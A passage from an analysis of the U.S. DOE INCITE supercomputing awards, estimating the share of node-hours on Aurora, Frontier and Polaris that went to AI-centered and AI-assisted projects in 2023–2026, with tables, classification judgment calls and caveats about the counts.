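| Also those using machine learning in their own simulations or searches | 19 | 5,209,000 (13.6%) | 5,145,000 (22.7%) | 820,000 (31.5%) |
| Also those producing data for later machine learning (high figure) | 23 | 6,909,000 (18.1%) | 6,185,000 (27.3%) | 970,000 (37.3%) |
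| Also four unclear cases | 27 | 8,469,000 (22.1%) | 7,305,000 (32.3%) | 1,020,000 (39.2%) |

The allocations on the fact sheets add up exactly to the published totals for Aurora and Polaris, but not for Frontier. One Frontier fact sheet, for James Stone's black hole simulations, gives the allocation as "1,00,000" node-hours. If that means one million, the Frontier allocations add up to 38,456,000, about 0.5% above the published total. If it means 100,000, they fall 1.9% short. Stone's summary doesn't mention AI, so the misprint doesn't affect the AI hours.

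INCITE's announcement of the 2025 awards also differs from the fact sheets on two projects. It lists 300,000 Polaris hours for Darrin York's drug discovery project at Rutgers University, while his fact sheet lists 200,000. The Polaris total only adds up with the lower number, so the fact sheet is probably right. For Vyacheslav Bryantsev's project at Oak Ridge, which uses AI to model molten salts, the announcement lists 780,000 Frontier hours and the fact sheet lists 250,000. Using the larger number would raise the high figure for Frontier from 18.1% to 19.4%.

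### The AI-centered projects

| Leader | What the team trains or runs | 2025 node-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Arvind Ramanathan, Argonne | Language models of the genomes of viruses, bacteria and more complex organisms | 1,600,000 Aurora, 150,000 Polaris |
| Noah Smith, Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence | OLMo v.2.0, an open language model | 1,000,000 Frontier |
| Rick Stevens, Argonne and University of Chicago | AuroraGPT, a foundation model for science | 770,000 Aurora, 150,000 Polaris |
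| Dmytro Kozakov, Stony Brook University | Models of how proteins interact in health and disease | 450,000 Frontier |
| Nicola Ferrier, Argonne | Neural networks that trace brain cells in microscope images | 250,000 Aurora |
| Aris Tsaris, Oak Ridge | ORBIT, a foundation model for weather and climate | 209,000 Frontier |
| Venkatasubramanian Viswanathan, University of Michigan | A foundation model for crystals, aimed at better batteries | 200,000 Polaris |
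| Mohammed AlQuraishi, Columbia University | Models that predict which proteins bind to each other | 100,000 Polaris |

With so few projects, one award can change the result a lot. Ramanathan's project has 61% of the AI-centered hours on Aurora, and without it the low figure there would drop from 11.6% to 4.5%. The high percentage on Polaris comes from four awards on a machine with few hours available.

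The largest simulation awards are bigger than any of these. Adam Burrows of Princeton University received 3,000,000 node-hours on Aurora to simulate exploding stars, more than all the AI-centered projects there combined.

AI use also varies widely by field. Eight of the 13 projects that the U.S. Department of Energy lists under biological sciences are AI-centered or AI-assisted, compared with only one of the 24 in physics. The physics projects hold about 43% of the Aurora hours and 37% of the Frontier hours, so the program's totals depend heavily on a field whose teams rarely mention AI. Some biologists still describe their work purely as simulation. The department's *2019 INCITE Awards* lists 220,000 Summit hours for Ivaylo Ivanov of Georgia State University to model the molecular machines that control genes. His 2025 award of 400,000 Frontier hours continues this work, and its summary does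 not mention machine learning.

### What the AI-assisted projects do

Four of the 15 AI-assisted projects use machine learning to predict the forces between atoms. Boris Kozinsky's team at Harvard trains a model on accurate quantum calculations, then uses it to simulate reactions inside batteries and on catalysts. The other three are Bryantsev's molten-salt project, Giuseppe Barca's drug project at the University of Melbourne, and Aiichiro Nakano's work on quantum materials at the University of Southern California.

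Three projects apply machine learning to turbulence. Jonathan MacArt of the University of Notre Dame puts deep learning inside an aerodynamics program, and Kenneth Jansen of the University of Colorado Boulder trains a neural network while the flow simulation runs. Pui Kuen Yeung of the Georgia Institute of Technology plans to combine turbulence simulations on 35 trillion grid points with machine learning.

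Two more projects use machine learning to help search for new molecules or materials. Peter Coveney's team at University College London looks for drug candidates by combining machine learning with physics-based calculations. Eliu Huerta's team at Argonne uses generative AI to propose porous materials that could capture carbon dioxide, then checks them with atomic simulations.

Zhihong Lin of the University of California, Irvine, combines fusion simulations with deep learning. Marcos Sotomayor of the University of Chicago simulates the inner ear using protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold 3.

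The remaining four projects mainly produce data that researchers will later use for machine learning. They are Aleksei Aksimentiev's protein-sequencing simulations at the University of Illinois, Jie Liang's models of genome folding at the University of Illinois Chicago, Stephan Priebe's aircraft engine simulations at GE Aerospace, and Carlo Scalo's hypersonic flow simulations at Purdue University.

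### Three cases

AuroraGPT is easy to classify as AI. Stevens and his colleagues plan to collect scientific data, train models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), refine them as chat assistants, and test them on scientific tasks. The project has 3.4% of the Aurora hours and 5.8% of the Polaris hours, and the low figure includes all of its hours.

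A particle physics project led by Andreas Kronfeld of Fermilab calculates how quarks behave by dividing space and time into a grid, then compares the results with precise experiments. Its summary doesn't mention AI. The project received 1,500,000 Aurora node-hours (6.6%), nearly twice as many as AuroraGPT, and 1,000,000 Frontier node-hours (2.6%).

Aksimentiev's project is harder to classify. His team wants to read the sequence of a protein by pulling it through a tiny pore. Each part of the protein blocks the electric current through the pore slightly differently, but the signals are hard to interpret. The team will simulate these blockages atom by atom, then use the results to develop a machine learning algorithm that can decode real measurements. The simulations probably need most of the 900,000 Frontier node-hours, even though the goal is the algorithm.

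This award makes up 2.4% of Frontier's total. It is counted as AI-assisted, so it is included in the high figure of 18.1% but not in the low figure of 4.3%. Counting it as ordinary simulation would lower the high figure to 15.7%, while counting it as AI-centered because of its goal would raise the low figure to 6.7%.

### Other judgment calls

Huerta's project has "Generative AI-Driven" in its title, but his team does not say how the computing is split between the AI and the simulations that check its proposals. Counting the project as AI-centered would raise the low figure to 5.3% on Frontier and 13.3% on Aurora.

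Four projects in the table are unclear because of how their descriptions are worded. Markus Eisenbach of Oak Ridge and Martin Rieth of Sandia National Laboratories refer to "data-driven" models, which may or may not involve machine learning. Nicholas Frontiere of Argonne will build "emulators", fast approximations of his simulations of the universe, but doesn't name a method. Anouar Benali of Qubit Pharmaceuticals mentions AI only as one of the existing approaches that his quantum simulations should improve on.

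The count probably misses some AI use. Ivan Oleynik of the University of South Florida has 800,000 node-hours on Frontier and 300,000 on Aurora for "quantum-accurate" simulations of billions of atoms. Direct quantum calculations cannot handle that many atoms, so his team probably uses machine-learned forces. The project's summary doesn't mention them, so the project is counted as having no AI.

### Comparison with 2023

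By the same rule, one of the 56 projects in the U.S. Department of Energy's *2023 INCITE Awards* was AI-centered and nine were AI-assisted. Together they made up 18% of that year's projects, compared with 28% in 2025. Three more 2023 projects were unclear. Counting the unclear projects in both years raises the shares to 23% and 33%, so the increase is about ten percentage points either way.

| Machine, 2023 | Total on fact sheets | AI-centered | AI-assisted included |
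|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 17,109,000 | 990,000 (5.8%) | 2,840,000 (16.6%) |
| Frontier | 19,880,000 | 0 | 1,520,000 (7.6%) |
| Theta | 18,950,000 | 0 | 4,200,000 (22.2%) |
| Polaris | 1,810,000 | 0 | 575,000 (31.8%) |

Frontier and Polaris appear in both years, so their shares can be compared directly. On Frontier, the high figure rose from 7.6% to 18.1%. Part of this increase may be AI work that would previously have run on Summit, which left the program after 2023. The large share on Theta is also hard to interpret, because more than half of those hours went to two simulation projects whose teams expected only that their data would later be useful for machine learning.

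Changes in wording may account for some of the growth. Yeung and Liang both had awards in 2023, but neither mentioned machine learning in that year's summary. However, Chris Wolverton of Northwestern University has a materials project with the same title in both years, and only the 2023 summary mentions machine learning, as something other researchers do with materials databases.

The summaries also seem to leave out a lot of AI use. Joubert and colleagues, who read full proposals, found that 31% of INCITE projects on Summit were actively using AI by early 2022. In the 2023 fact sheets, only five of the 32 Summit projects, or 16%, are described as using AI or producing data for it. AI use is unlikely to have halved in a year. More likely, teams describe methods in their proposals that they leave out of public summaries. The 28% for 2025 is therefore not evidence of a decline from the survey's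 31%.

New awards and renewals were about equally likely to involve AI in 2025. The fact sheets label 49 projects as new and 32 as renewals, and AI was involved in 14 of the new projects (29%) and nine of the renewals (28%). A few labels must be wrong, since Bykov counts 45 new projects and 36 renewals, but correcting them is unlikely to reveal a large gap.

### The arrival of large models

The only AI-centered project of 2023 was already about foundation models. Irina Rish of the University of Montreal received 990,000 node-hours on Summit to train large networks on text, images and other kinds of data. Her team planned to measure how the models' abilities change as model size, training data and computing power increase, and to apply the models to healthcare and brain imaging.

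At least four more AI-centered projects followed in 2024. Abhinav Bhatele of the University of Maryland led one on training neural networks. Ramanathan, AlQuraishi and Ferrier led the other three, which were not among the 2023 awards but appear as renewals in the U.S. Department of Energy's 2025 list. AlQuraishi's team had built OpenFold, a version of the protein-structure system AlphaFold2 that other researchers can train themselves. Ramanathan's team had trained language models on the genomes of the COVID-19 virus to predict dangerous variants, and wanted to extend the method to much larger genomes.

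The 2025 awards added general-purpose language models. AuroraGPT is meant for science, and OLMo v.2.0 partly for studying AI itself. Smith's OLMo team argues that researchers cannot properly examine the best commercial models because companies keep the training data and code private. The team plans to release both for OLMo.

A large model can use up an award quickly. Tsaris and his colleagues had already tested ORBIT with up to 100 billion parameters on 24,576 of Frontier's GPUs, or about 6,100 nodes. At that scale, the project's 209,000 node-hours would last about 34 hours.

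In INCITE's 2026 awards, the RNA drug project led by Jean-Philip Piquemal received 1,300,000 node-hours on Aurora, more than AuroraGPT received there in 2025. David Trebotich of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory received 1,000,000 node-hours on Frontier for "AI-Controlled" modeling of underground heat. His 2025 award was for simulating fractures in rock, with no mention of AI.

### Why node-hours can mislead

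Node-hours can understate how important AI is to a project. Barca's drug project uses a neural network to estimate the forces between atoms and switches to a full quantum calculation when the network's estimate is too uncertain. Suppose a simulation needs 1,000 force calculations, each taking one node-hour by the quantum method and almost nothing by the network. If the network handles 950 of them, the simulation takes about 50 node-hours instead of 1,000, and nearly all of that time goes to the 50 quantum calculations. A better network would reduce the node-hours further.

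A surrogate model can also save computing time outside the program. In 2023, Lin's team planned to train one on its fusion simulations because the simulations were too slow to help control a reactor in real time. INCITE's records would include the hours used to produce the training data, but not the surrogate's later use at a reactor.

AI projects can also use hours for conventional computing, so counting every hour as AI computing would be the opposite error. Piquemal's project could spend most of its 1,300,000 hours on the quantum simulations that produce training data for its foundation model. Under the rule used here for 2025, it would count as AI-assisted, despite having "Foundation Models" in its title. Sarah Elliott of Argonne has 1,200,000 Aurora hours in 2026 to calculate the rates of chemical reactions, partly because AI models of chemistry need better data. Her project would also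 count as AI-assisted, even if it used all of its hours for conventional calculations.

The award lists give the hours allocated, not the hours used, so each group's share of hours used could be different.
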